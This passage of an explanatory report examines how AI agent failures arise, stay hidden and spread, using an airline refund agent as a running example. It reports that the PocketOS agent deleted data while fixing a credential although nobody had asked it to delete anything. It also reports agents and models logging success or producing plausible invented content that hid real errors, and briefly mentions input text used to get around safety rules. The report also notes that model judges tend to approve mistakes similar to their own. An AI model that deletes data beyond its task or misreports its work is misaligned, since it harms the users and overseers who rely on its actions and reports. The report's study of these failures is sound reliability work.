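The reason for the deletion was also unusual. Oppenheimer and colleagues found that most operator errors happened during normal maintenance, and only a few while someone was fixing another problem. The PocketOS agent was fixing the mismatched credential, and nobody had asked it to delete anything. Abdelwahab argues that this is typical, because an agent works from an interpretation of its task that can drift, and after a mistake it tends to carry on instead of asking for help. One accident can't establish that, but researchers could easily test it by giving agents tasks with an obstacle and recording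 how often they stop to ask for help.

Some of the model failures in the 150 incidents also have no close equivalent in the older studies. In 12 incidents, the model invented answers from irrelevant documents. A conventional program can produce wrong results from bad data, but it doesn't make up a convincing answer when the right information is missing. In six incidents, someone used the model's input text to get around its safety rules.

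### More changes and the same safeguards

Agents can also make old causes more frequent by working faster. Suppose the airline's operators make ten changes a week and one in 1,000 does serious damage, so serious damage happens about once every two years. If an agent is equally careful but makes 1,000 changes a week, it will happen about once a week. To keep it to once every two years, the agent would have to do serious damage only once in 100,000 changes, or the airline would have to make more mistakes reversible.

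Delayed deletion does the second of these. If 99% of harmful deletions could be undone in time, an agent could make 100 times as many deletions as a person without causing more permanent losses. Crane and Abdelwahab disagree about much else, but both want the surrounding software to limit what an agent can destroy. The airline would also have to practise restoring its data, since the tape backup in the 2003 story appeared to protect data for a year and a half when it didn't.

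Google's response to the wildcard accident could also help prevent accidents with agents. An operator taking many devices out of service must now list both the devices to remove and the devices to keep, and the software rejects the request if the lists conflict. Google requires the lists to come from separate data sources. Agents would need that separation, because an agent that mistakes a production database for a test copy could make the same mistake in both lists.

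## How quickly are agent failures noticed and repaired?

An agent that makes 1,000 changes a week can repeat a mistake many times before anyone notices. The damage depends on how long the mistake stays hidden, how fast engineers repair the cause, and whether someone can undo what the agent did. Most outage statistics cover only part of this, because they measure how long a service was unavailable.

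### What downtime leaves out

Engineers often summarise outages by their mean time to repair, the average time between a failure and the return of normal service. According to Dark Reading, manufacturers first used this measure for broken physical parts. Together with mean time to failure, it gives a system's availability, the share of time that it works:

availability = mean time to failure / (mean time to failure + mean time to repair)

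If the airline's booking site runs for 500 hours between failures and each repair takes an hour, its availability is 500/501, or 99.8%.

The usual measure of availability works for failures that stop a system, but it misses those in which the system keeps running and makes mistakes. If the refund agent answered every customer within seconds but overpaid some of them for nine days, its measured availability for that period would be 100%.

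In a related problem that cloud engineers call gray failure, part of a system works badly and users suffer while the system's own monitors report that it is healthy. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) traces the idea to a 2017 paper by Huang and colleagues. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) gives the example of a server that passes every routine check even though one of its processor cores is faulty. According to *A model of actors and grey failures* (2022), the usual defences can be useless or even harmful in these cases. For instance, software that sends new requests to the least busy server may send more of them to one that quickly returns wrong answers.

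Users normally notice a gray failure even if the monitors don't, but an agent's silent failure can escape them too.

### Why average outage durations mislead

Even for ordinary outages, the average duration is a poor guide to how long an incident will last. The Verica Open Incident Database collects public reports of software incidents, from social media posts to detailed post-mortems. *Rethinking Reliability* (Nash, 2022), written by the database's creator, describes almost 10,000 reports from 613 organisations. Most incidents were short, but a few were extremely long. ITOps Times reports that more than half of the incidents in the database's 2021 edition appeared to outsiders to end within two hours. One company took 116 hours over an incident that involved updating some logs and didn't worry the company much.

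Suppose a company has nine incidents of one hour and one of 116 hours. The median is one hour, but the mean is 12.5 hours. If the company halves the length of the nine ordinary incidents, the mean falls only to about 12 hours. If it improves nothing but has no very long incident the next year, the mean falls to one hour.

In *Incident Metrics in SRE*, Davidovič used simulations to test whether companies could detect real improvements by comparing average repair times. He took past incidents from Google and other companies, shortened half of them, and compared the averages. Nash repeated the experiment with about 7,000 incidents. In about a third of the simulations, mean time to repair appeared to get worse.

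The recorded start and end of an outage also depend on who records them. *Cloud Uptime Archive* (Talluri, Niewenhuis and colleagues, 2025) combined operators' status pages with failure reports from users and counts of people playing online games. On 13 July 2020, GitHub began investigating a major failure at 4:06 a.m. UTC and identified the cause at 5:53. Users started reporting it only as the European morning went on. Four of GitHub's five major failures in the comparison overlapped with user reports, as did two of Amazon Web Services' four. Many minor failures on the status pages had no matching user reports.

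Talluri and colleagues found that the median web service failure lasted at least as long as the median in records from up to 20 years earlier. The longest failures were 4 to 10 times shorter, as measured by the 95th percentile (the duration that only one failure in 20 exceeds). The older records mainly cover hardware and workstations, so the comparison may reflect different kinds of system as much as progress in repair.

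A long outage isn't necessarily a serious one. Nash found no meaningful correlation between duration and severity in incidents from companies' status pages. Talluri and colleagues also found none in operators' reports, but they found a weak correlation (about 0.3) in user reports and player counts. Operators may therefore miss some of the harm users experience. However, about two-thirds of user reports for GitHub were complaints that the website was down, so such reports would reveal little about a service that stayed up and gave wrong answers.

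### Twenty-two silent failures in one agent system

Wu's study is a rare record of how long an agent's failures stayed hidden. The agent is a personal assistant that had been running since March 2026. It answers messages on WhatsApp and Discord, keeps a collection of notes, and runs about 40 scheduled jobs, some of which use language models to write daily summaries. It had 4,286 automated tests of its code and 827 checks on its configuration and behaviour.

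Between 9 April and 2 June, Wu documented 22 incidents in which the system failed while all its automated indicators looked normal. Wu sorted them by how each error escaped notice.

| How the error escaped notice | Incidents | Time hidden | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| The live computer behaved differently from the test computer | 1, plus 6 smaller events | Hours to weeks | A safety feature relied on a command that Macs don't have |
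| The design rested on a wrong assumption | 4 | Days | A program looked for a file in three wrong places, then carried on without it for five days |
| Software discarded the error or its cause | 5 | Hours to days | An alert gave only a general error code when a model supplier's free quota had run out |
| A model or fallback program produced plausible false content | 4 | Hours to days | A digest announced a software release that had never happened |
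| Someone missed an operating step, or a diagnostic tool misled them | 8 | Up to 60 days | Backups to an external disk failed |

Wu reports an overall range of 13 hours to 60 days. In the 13-hour case, the agent saved the note "task complete" in a file whose name had a special meaning in the surrounding software. The software then prompted the model to answer every message with a short code and deleted that code before sending the reply, so the user received nothing.

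The 60-day failure lasted so long partly because the Mac's security settings blocked the diagnostic tools as well as the backups. The settings kept scheduled programs from reading the disk, and the system recorded the tools' empty results as normal. Wu ruled out six explanations before finding the right one in the operating system's log.

A person reading the assistant's output found about 70% of the silent failures, typically because a summary looked shallow or hadn't arrived. Wu also set aside 30 minutes a week to look at the system as a user would. The automated tests found almost none, partly because Wu's selection criteria excluded failures that a test caught in time.

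### How an error message became a news story

In one incident, a model masked an error by doing its normal job. Every night, the assistant used a model to extract the main points from about 290 notes and then find themes across the results.

1. Text copied from the web contained a malformed character, which made a program stop halfway through writing a request to the model.
2. The software that passes requests to the model rejected the incomplete request with the message "HTTP Error 400: Bad JSON".
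3. A logging function printed this message to the channel that the job used for its results.
4. The job saved the error messages as if they were the main points of the notes.
5. The model looked for a theme in them and wrote a confident analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis". Hugging Face is a site where people share AI models, and the crisis didn't exist.
6. The assistant sent the analysis to the user as part of a routine digest.

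An ordinary program assembling the digest would probably have printed the error messages, and the user would have seen at once that something had broken. The model turned them into readable prose, which hid the errors. Wu calls this kind of failure "fail-plausible".

The most important repair was a single change to one command, which sent error messages to a separate channel. Cleaning up the malformed character would have fixed that night's problem, but any other error in the first stage could still have made the assistant fail in the same way.

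Agents can also fail silently without inventing anything. *Graph-Based Self-Healing Tool Routing for Cost-Efficient LLM Agents* (2026) tested LangGraph, a framework that moves an agent through a planned series of steps. In 3 of 19 scenarios (16%), the agent skipped a step, raised no error and finished with output that looked normal. The paper proposes a rival design and the scenarios involve deliberate failures, so the 16% is not an estimate of how often deployed agents fail this way.

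### Whether the repairs lasted

Wu examined whether the system's checks could have prevented the first 15 incidents. The checks in place before each incident would have fully caught none and given partial warning of two. The checks added afterwards would at least partly block 13 of the 15 from recurring.

Some failures recurred after being repaired. Two days after engineers added a missing line of code to one program, an automated tool left the same line out of eight others. Wu reports that every recurrence followed a repair to a single instance, and that no failure recurred once an automated check covered the whole class of mistake. But the study ended on 11 June, when even the oldest of these checks had been in place for only a few weeks. New kinds of silent failure also kept appearing at a roughly constant rate, which a reliability growth model would not predict.

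A repair can also look successful without helping the user. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (Wu, 2026) describes a nightly summary that drew nearly all its citations from one month of notes. The first repair passed all 22 of its new tests but only moved the bias to a different month. The tests checked that the new code ran as designed, but not which months appeared in the summary. Wu found the mistake by reading the summary again.

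### An automated reader

Wu then built a program to do some of this reading. It searches the assistant's output for signs of past failures, such as error codes in a news summary, and asks a language model to judge anything suspicious. The model must quote its evidence exactly, and the program discards any quotation it can't find in the text.

In tests of the search rules alone, the program caught all six examples of known failures and raised no false alarms on four good summaries. It missed all four examples of new kinds of failure. It also could not have caught most of the assistant's past failures, because 16 of the 24 incidents Wu had labelled by then had produced no text for it to read. A failed backup, for example, doesn't appear in a news digest.

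The program raised no alarms in its first 12 recorded days of full operation, or in 56 later daily runs up to 5 October. But in August, Wu noticed that a summary contained an invented credibility label and too high a rating for a social media post, and the program had no rule for either mistake.

It also had ten silent failures of its own during development. In one, it read the first 2,000 characters of a document and reported that the document was cut off. In another, it scanned only three disabled jobs for five days and logged each run as a success.

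In September, Wu found a failure that had lasted about five months. Two jobs had been saving notes with a command that the notes program didn't recognize. The program saved part of the command instead of the content and reported success, which produced 327 useless notes. Wu discovered this only because an unrelated check returned zero when it should have returned a positive number. The failure must have begun around the end of April, so it was probably happening during the eight-week study, which could include only failures that someone had found. The longest time a failure in the system went unnoticed may therefore be well over 60 days.

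### How far one system's record can be trusted

Wu owns and runs the assistant, classified the incidents without independent reviewers, and wrote the analyses and both papers with help from Anthropic's model Claude. Because the study includes only silent failures, it can't show what share of all failures are silent. An owner who reads the output closely every week will also find more problems than most users would, so people at another company might find a smaller share of the failures or find them later.

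Microsoft's records suggest that poor automatic detection affects more than one assistant. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) compared incidents in Microsoft's generative AI services with those in its other cloud services, up to February 2024. People, rather than monitors, reported 38.3% of the AI incidents and 13.7% of the others. The monitors for the AI services also had a higher false alarm rate (11.0% against 3.8%), and the AI incidents took about 1.7 times as long to bring under control.

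In 14.5% of the severe AI incidents, the service returned invalid output without an error, for instance because its quality had dropped or a content filter had malfunctioned. These services supply models and are not agents. Nearly half were still in development or preview, so their monitoring may have improved since. The problem was more common in the newer study of systems with several AI components, where about half of the 150 incidents involved systems that produced wrong output while passing their health checks.

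### Which actions can be undone

Once someone notices a bad software release, engineers can often return to the previous version before they understand what went wrong. Chen and colleagues found that Microsoft's engineers dealt with 15.2% of the severe AI incidents by rolling back a change and only 7.6% by correcting code, although code bugs had caused 21.5% of them.

The airline could roll back its agent's instructions in the same way, which would prevent further wrong refunds but wouldn't recover the money already paid. *Revisable by Design* (2026) distinguishes an agent's context, which engineers can always cut back to an earlier point, from the agent's changes to the outside world, which may be permanent. Researchers have rarely studied how to undo either. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found that 27 of 435 works offered any form of rollback, and fewer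 still could reverse outside actions such as payments or deletions.

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sorts 536 tools that agents can use into five classes. The table's last column applies these classes to the airline.

| Class | Tools | Share | Airline example |
|---|---|---|---|
| No effect | 333 | 62% | Looking up a booking |
| Restorable: the agent can put back a saved earlier state, and no outsider has seen the change | 31 | 6% | Editing an internal note |
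| Compensable: a further action gives an acceptable result at a known cost | 18 | 3% | Moving a passenger to the wrong flight, if moving them back costs a fixed fee |
| Hard to recover: a person or outside process must help | 39 | 7% | Overpaying a refund |
| Irreversible | 115 | 21% | Sending one customer's details to another |

Of the 203 tools that change anything, 57% are classed as irreversible. These labels are drafts that Waghmare and Sufi prepared with AI assistance. When Sufi reviewed a selection, again with AI suggestions, only 75 of 148 ratings matched the drafts, and most of the others were more severe than the drafts. A count of tools also doesn't measure how often agents use them. In Anthropic's sample of customers' agents, only 0.8% of tool calls appeared irreversible.

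A mistaken action can become harder to undo the longer it goes unnoticed. Waghmare and Sufi tested this with files that an agent had edited and a second writer had then changed. Restoring the saved copy removed the agent's edit but also erased the later work in all eight cases. A method that merged the versions kept the later work when the two edits were in different paragraphs. When both edits were on the same line, it left the file unchanged for a person to resolve.

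Time limits have a similar effect. After the PocketOS accident, Railway added a 48-hour delay to deletions, which protects customers who notice within that time. It would not have helped when a failure went unnoticed for five days or for 60.

### What to record beside recovery time

Suppose the airline's agent has two failures in a month. In the first, it goes offline for about four hours. In the second, a change to its instructions makes it overpay on 2% of its 1,000 daily requests, and the airline can recover only 60% of the overpayments.

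| | Agent goes offline | Agent overpays |
|---|---|---|
| Time until someone notices | 5 minutes | 9 days |
| Time from notice to repair | 4 hours | 10 minutes |
| Wrong payments before anyone notices | 0 | 180 |
| Payments the airline never recovers | 0 | 72 |

If the airline starts the clock when someone notices, the second failure seems 24 times better than the first. Counting from the first wrong payment would correct the order but would still leave out the amount of damage, which is roughly:

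permanent wrong actions = wrong actions per day × days until the agent stops making them × share that nobody can undo

In this example, 20 wrong payments a day for nine days, 40% of them permanent, comes to 20 × 9 × 0.4 = 72 permanent wrong payments. Halving the nine days before detection would prevent 90 wrong payments, 36 of them permanent, while halving the ten-minute repair would prevent less than a tenth of one. Wu's experience was similar, with silent failures taking 10 to 100 times longer to detect than to repair.

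Public incident records rarely include what this calculation needs. *The Scary Truth About Incident Metrics* (Nash, 2022) lists the fields in the VOID, which records an incident's duration where possible but has no separate field for time to detection. Wu proposes that reports on agents also state how long each failure went unnoticed and who noticed it. The airline should add how many wrong actions the agent took before then, how many of those were reversible, and how many were reversed. Because detection times are likely to be as skewed as outage durations, it should report the median and the longest cases instead of an average.

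An operator can estimate in advance how long a failure would stay hidden. If staff check m random replies a day and a share p of replies are wrong, the chance of finding at least one error each day is 1 − (1 − p)^m. The average wait in days is 1 divided by that chance. Both figures assume that staff recognise every error they see.

| Share of replies that are wrong | Average wait with 10 checks a day | Average wait with 50 checks a day |
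|---|---|---|
| 2% | 5.5 days | 1.6 days |
| 0.1% | 100 days | 20 days |

Rare errors could stay hidden for weeks even with 50 checks a day. The airline would do better to shift some of its checks from reversible actions to irreversible ones.

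## Does adding a second agent as a check make failures rarer?

Random checks by staff are slow to find rare errors. The airline could instead have a second agent review every refund before the money goes out. If each agent fails on one task in 100 and their failures are independent, both will fail on one task in 10,000 (0.01 × 0.01).

This arithmetic works well for hardware, because parts tend to wear out at different times. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* (Eckhardt and colleagues, 1991) cautions that the same conclusion doesn't automatically hold for software, whose failures come from design mistakes. Running the same conventional program twice provides no check, because it will fail on the same inputs both times. Software engineers therefore tried N-version programming, in which several people or teams write the same program separately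 and the system uses the majority's answer. They hoped that programs written independently would also fail independently.

### Knight and Leveson's experiment

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Nine students at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program from the same specification without discussing it with one another. The program had to read simulated radar data and decide whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Once a program had passed 200 random test cases, Knight and Leveson ran it on a million more and compared its results with those of a well-tested reference program.

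The 27 programs were reliable individually. Six never failed, and the average program failed on about 700 of the million cases. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 cases, compared with the roughly 126 expected if they had failed independently. Eight programs failed together on two of the cases. One Virginia program failed on 323 cases, and one Irvine program failed on all 323, although by chance the two would probably not have failed together even once.

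Some programmers had made the same mistake. A program can check whether three points lie on a straight line by measuring the angle at one of them, which is either 0 or 180 degrees if they do. More than one programmer remembered only one of those angles. This fault caused one program to fail 231 times and another to fail 37 times, and whenever the second failed, the first did too.

Voting still reduced the average failure rate, from 700 per million cases for a single program to about 40 for a group of three. If the programs had failed independently, the groups would have failed only about once per million cases.

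### The criticism and the reply

Avižienis, who had helped invent N-version programming, and his former students Kelly, Lyu and Joseph objected strongly. They argued that Knight and Leveson had measured the results of a casual classroom exercise, that the problem was too small to allow much variety, and that 200 acceptance tests were too few. Their own group at UCLA had developed six versions of a flight control program under stricter rules and found only one identical pair among the 82 faults it removed before acceptance.

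Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that their programs had failed less often than those in any UCLA experiment with published failure rates. The UCLA group had also counted identical faults, but independence concerns failures, and two quite different faults can make programs fail on the same input. Nobody had tested the six UCLA programs for independence.

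A NASA-led team that included Kelly gave the best answer to the critics. It tested 20 programs developed by a method close to UCLA's and also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently. The critics were right that short programs by students may not represent industrial software, but they had also used student programmers. Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to the one problem they studied and never claimed that N-version programming was useless.

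### Why separate work leads to shared failures

*A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) showed that programs written in complete isolation from each other can still fail on the same inputs, just because some inputs are harder than others.

Let θ(x) be the chance that a randomly chosen programmer's program fails on input x. If two programmers work separately, the chance that both programs fail on x is θ(x)². Averaging over all the inputs that users send gives:

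chance that both fail = mean of θ² = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ

If two agents failed independently, the probability that both fail on the same input would be (mean of θ)², where θ is the probability that an agent fails on a given input. The actual probability is higher by the variance of θ, which is zero only if every input is equally hard, so in practice joint failures will be more common than they would be under independence.

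The same reasoning applies to two agents. Suppose 90% of the airline's tasks are easy and 10% are hard:

| Tasks | Share of tasks | One agent fails | Both agents fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90% | 0.1% | 0.0001% |
| Hard | 10% | 50% | 25% |
| All | 100% | 5.09% | 2.5% |

If the two agents failed independently, both would fail on 0.26% of tasks (0.0509²), but the true figure is nearly ten times higher. Almost all of the first agent's failures are on hard tasks, where the second agent also fails about half the time. The second agent therefore misses about half of the failures it was supposed to catch.

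Adding a third agent and taking a majority vote would hardly help. The majority would still be wrong on half of the hard tasks, so the overall failure rate would be 5.0%, compared with 0.75% if the agents failed independently. If each agent failed on 60% of the hard tasks, the majority would fail on 65% of them, so voting would be worse than using a single agent. Eckhardt and Lee found the same effect for any input on which more than half of programs fail.

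The airline would do better to compare two agents' answers and send disagreements to staff. For a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to approve a refund, the agents would disagree on about 5.2% of tasks, and errors would go undetected only on the 2.5% where both are wrong. Knight and Leveson describe a Swedish railway system that worked this way, turning the signals red whenever its two programs disagreed.

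### The same experiment with coding agents

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with AI agents as the programmers. It used the original specification and 69 combinations of coding tool, model and programming language. Of the resulting programs, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests and were then run on the million cases.

More than half of the 48 programs never failed. The others failed together on 429 cases, compared with about 115 expected if their failures were independent. The most common mistake was again geometrical. To find the smallest circle that encloses three points, many programs drew the circle that passes through all three, which is sometimes too big. Programs by different agents, in different languages, often failed on exactly the same cases.

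Majority voting among three programs cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. However, one very poor program, with 10,469 failures, accounts for more than half of the single-program average. Without it, that average would be 173, so voting is a smaller improvement over the other programs. Voting protected well against one bad program but much less against a mistake that many programs shared.

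### Do different models make the same mistakes?

Coding agents are a close match for the original experiment, but the airline's agents would be answering requests. A wrong answer gets past two agents unnoticed only if both give the same wrong answer.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often models give the same wrong answer. They compared every pair among 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When both models in a pair were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On a second set of questions, with 349 models and usually more answers to choose from, the figures were 42% and 13%.

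These effects multiply. In the airline example, if the agents give the same wrong answer 60% of the time when both fail, 1.5% of tasks will have a matching wrong answer (2.5% × 0.6). Assuming independent failures and random wrong answers would give an estimate of about 0.09%.

Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often in their errors. More accurate models did too, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for those similarities. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) also found, in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, that models' mistakes became more alike as the models became more capable.

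Other studies suggest the opposite. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had 12 models write programs for 224 problems, and the stronger models' failures overlapped less with those of other models. Part of the difference may be that this study counted failures on the same test, whereas Kim and colleagues looked at whether wrong answers matched. Stronger models could fail together less often but still give the same plausible wrong answer when they do.

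How strongly two models' errors correlate also depends on the type of task. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The errors of Claude and Gemini had a correlation of 0.74, far above the 0.1 to 0.3 that is typical of human forecasters. But in *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), which covers 62 quite different tasks, the correlation between Claude and Gemini was only 0.12, while the weaker models' errors correlated at 0.90. An airline therefore can't assume that a correlation measured on other tasks holds for refunds.

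Results for pairs of models can also understate how often a large group fails together. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) found that 67 models all missed the same 17 of 330 maths problems, or 5.2%. A statistical model fitted to how often pairs failed together predicted half as many shared misses. Some of the 17 may not be real failures, because a wrong answer key would mark correct answers as misses.

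### Models as judges of other models

A reviewing agent usually sees the first agent's answer and decides whether to accept it. If the reviewer would have made the same mistake, it will probably approve the answer.

Kim and colleagues simulated one model checking another by using one model's answers as the key for marking the others. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had given the same answer. The effect was often larger for models from the judge's own company.

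Goel and colleagues had nine models judge written answers from 39 models, without an answer key. Qwen2.5-72B judged 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B to be correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. Yet the Llama model did better on multiple-choice versions of the questions, getting 51% right against 41%. All nine judges favoured models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. A judge from another company can therefore still be biased if it makes similar mistakes to the model it is checking.

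A panel of judges adds less than its size suggests. If the errors of n judges have an average correlation of γ, the panel is worth roughly this many independent judges:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)γ)

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.39 among nine models, which makes the panel equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items, compared with less than one expected if they were independent. Adding more judges of the same kind could never raise the effective number above 1/0.39, or about 2.6. *Odds Law* (2026) calculates that even at a correlation of 0.1, 1,000 voters are equivalent to about ten independent ones.

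### Voting among models and among repeated runs

Nogueira and colleagues found that single programs were fully correct 88% of the time, and majority votes among five were correct 91% of the time. This improvement was 44% of what voting would have given if the programs had failed independently. When all five programs came from the same model, the share fell to 24%. Changing the prompt's wording made almost no difference.

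A majority vote can also be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority of 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, while the best model answered 90.5% correctly. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions, so on about 14% of them a model had the correct answer but the majority did not. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

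Enlarging a committee of agents doesn't eliminate its errors when the agents tend to be wrong together. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) considers agents that are each wrong 20% of the time and uses correlations measured between models from different families. Even an infinitely large committee would be wrong about 4% to 18% of the time, depending on the correlation.

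The simplest way to combine answers by vote is to run one agent several times and take the most common answer, but this can only remove errors that vary from run to run. *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026) had models cast votes on behalf of individual voters, five times each. Claude gave the same vote all five times for more than 99% of voters, so for those voters five runs were no better than one.

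On whole tasks, agents often succeed on one run and fail on the next, so voting can change more results. If an agent is right on 60% of its runs of a task, the majority of five independent runs will be right 68% of the time, but if it is right on only 40%, that falls to 32%. Voting makes an agent more consistent, which means it fails more often on tasks that it usually gets wrong.

### When a second check does help

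A useful check has to be good at the tasks that the agent finds hard. The table shows three possible checks for the earlier agent that fails on half of the hard tasks. Each check has the same average failure rate as the agent, 5.09%.

| Where the check fails | Tasks on which both agent and check fail |
|---|---|
| On the same hard tasks as the agent | 2.5% |
| Equally often on every task | 0.26% |
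| Mostly on a different tenth of the tasks | 0.01% |

The worst of these checks lets through about 250 times as many failures as the best, although the best is no more accurate overall. If the two agents find different tasks difficult, a check can let through fewer failures than it would if they failed independently.

A different model family is the easiest change to make. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, tested 37 open models on nine sets of problems, with models accepting or rejecting one another's answers. They asked what share of the accepted answers would be right if the first model kept trying until the checker accepted one:

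share right = a·t / (a·t + (1 − a)·f)

Here a is the first model's accuracy, t is the share of right answers the checker accepts, and f is the share of wrong answers it accepts. Suppose a is 80% and t is 95%. Checking raises accuracy among accepted answers to 95% if f is 20%, but only to 83% if f is 80%.

Models gained least from checking their own answers and most from checks by a model from a different family. A checker accepted more wrong answers when its own solutions were more similar to the first model's. Strong reasoning models gained almost nothing from a separate self-check, possibly because they already check their work as they go. The models in this study are much weaker than the best ones of late 2026, so the size of these gains may be different for current models.

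Checks also helped more with Sudoku, logic and school mathematics than with factual questions. Anyone can verify a finished Sudoku without being able to solve it, but a checker usually has to know a fact to confirm it. A reviewing agent that misunderstands the bereavement policy will therefore catch few mistakes about bereavement refunds.

For some errors, the airline doesn't need a second model. A short program could compare each refund with the amount the customer paid, and it would catch a payment of $900 instead of $90 however persuasively the agent had explained it. The program would not detect that the agent had misread the policy, so the airline might still want a reviewing agent for that.

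The reviewer should work from the original policy and booking rather than the first agent's summary. If both agents receive a policy that is missing the paragraph on bereavement fares, they will probably make the same mistake even if they use very different models. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which several components fail for one shared reason.

Checks also reject correct decisions. In the earlier invented figures, the airline's agent fails on 260 of 10,000 requests. A reviewer that catches 80% of failures and wrongly rejects 5% of correct decisions would stop 208 failures and 487 correct decisions. Staff would have to look at 695 cases, and 52 failures would still get through.

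Before the airline relies on a second agent, it can measure how much the two agents' failures overlap by running both on 1,000 requests with known answers, in the same mix as real use, and counting the requests on which both fail. In the example with easy and hard tasks, it should find about 25, rather than the two or three expected if the failures were independent. This test works only because the failures are fairly common. For systems that must almost never fail, Butler and Finelli concluded in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment could establish that separately written versions fail independently.

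## How do small failures spread, and could agents spread them?

In a cascade, one component's failure makes others fail. A fault in one database, for example, could stop an airline's refunds, seat changes and check-in within minutes, even if the software for all three has no defects of its own. Two agents making the same mistake on a refund is not a cascade if neither affected the other.

Failures can spread through a system in several ways, and three of them matter most for agents:

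- A shared dependency fails. If the refund agent, the website and the check-in desks all look up bookings in one database, they all stop when it does.
- Retries overload a weakened service. Programs that get no answer ask again, and the extra requests slow the service down further.
- A wrong output becomes another component's input. If a pricing program reports that a $90 ticket cost $900, the refund agent may pay back $900.

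### How retries multiply

Suppose the refund agent's scaffold tries three times to reach the booking service before giving up. On each attempt, the booking service tries three times to reach an account service, which in turn tries three times to reach the database. If the database is down, one customer's request turns into 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 database requests. With r attempts at each of n layers, it turns into r^n.

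This growth is almost invisible while the database works. If each attempt fails with probability p, independently of the others, and the system makes at most m attempts, the average number of attempts per customer request is:

(1 − p^m) / (1 − p)

| Share of attempts that fail | Three tries at one layer (m = 3) | Three tries at each of three layers (m = 27) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 |
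| 90% | 2.7 | 9.4 |
| 100% | 3 | 27 |

An engineer who tested the system at a 10% failure rate would see only 11% more traffic and might conclude that the retries were harmless.

An agent can add a fourth layer of retries. When a tool returns an error, the model may call the tool again, and three tries there would raise the maximum to 81. The model may also switch to another tool that uses the same database. A limit on repeated calls to one tool wouldn't prevent that. The airline could avoid most of this by allowing retries at only one layer and capping the total for each customer's request.

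### Overloads that outlast their cause

Retries can also keep a service down after the original problem has gone. Suppose a database can handle 300 requests a second and normally gets 200. A network problem lasts one minute, and callers give up waiting and try each request three times instead of once. The database now gets 600 requests a second. Most of its answers arrive too late, so the callers keep retrying. The database stays overloaded after the network recovers, even though customers are still sending only 200 requests a second. Engineers would have to cut customers' requests below 100 a second to end the overload.

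Bronson and colleagues called this a metastable failure in 2021. In their terms, the database is stable below 100 requests a second, because it would recover from a brief overload by itself. Between 100 and 300 it works well but is vulnerable, because it might not recover from such an overload.

Companies run systems in the vulnerable state on purpose because it is cheaper. *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a database that can handle 300 requests a second. Adding a cache, which stores recent answers and handles 90% of requests, lets the same database support 3,000 a second. If the cache fails at that load, the database receives ten times as many requests as it can handle.

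Huang and colleagues searched hundreds of public incident reports for real cases and found 21, including four each at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure. Engineers' mistakes, such as a bad configuration, and undetected bugs triggered about 45% of them, and about 35% involved a spike in load. Retries kept more than half of the outages going. The outages lasted between 1.5 and 73.5 hours, most often four to ten. In more than 55% of cases, engineers had to reduce the load directly, for instance by dropping requests.

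Huang and colleagues had to use their judgement where a report didn't make clear what had sustained the overload. Companies also tend to publish reports only on severe outages, so the typical metastable failure may be shorter than the ones in these reports. The researchers think such failures are relatively infrequent, but they appear in many of the worst outages.

Effects other than retries can also sustain a failure, as happened at Twitter in a well-tuned service that had run for several years. During a test with unusually heavy traffic, waiting requests filled the service's memory. The program then spent more time clearing memory, which slowed its work and left more requests waiting. Operators cut the load to more than 20% below its level before the peak, but the success rate kept falling until they restarted the service.

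### Fourteen hours at AWS

AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes an outage in October 2025 that spread through shared dependencies, repeated work and wrong outputs. It began in the automation that maintains DNS records, which tell programs the network address of a service. AWS runs three independent copies of this automation for safety. One copy checked that its set of addresses was up to date, but then fell behind and wrote that set over a newer one. Another copy then deleted the old set, which left no address for DynamoDB, a database service, in AWS's northern Virginia region.

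| Time (Pacific) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 11:48 p.m. | Programs can't find DynamoDB, and other AWS services that need it begin to fail |
| 2:25 a.m. | Engineers restore the addresses, but the system that manages AWS's rental servers is now overloaded |
| 4:14 a.m. | Engineers limit that system's incoming work and begin restarting parts of it |
| 5:28 a.m. | Customers can start new servers again, but a backlog soon delays the servers' network connections |
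| 6:52 a.m. | Monitors detect that health checks are failing on healthy machines |
| 9:36 a.m. | Engineers stop the software from automatically taking groups of machines out of service |
| 2:20 p.m. | The main disruption ends |

Engineers repaired the original fault in 2 hours and 37 minutes, but the disruption lasted 14 hours and 32 minutes, with more than 80% of it coming after the repair.

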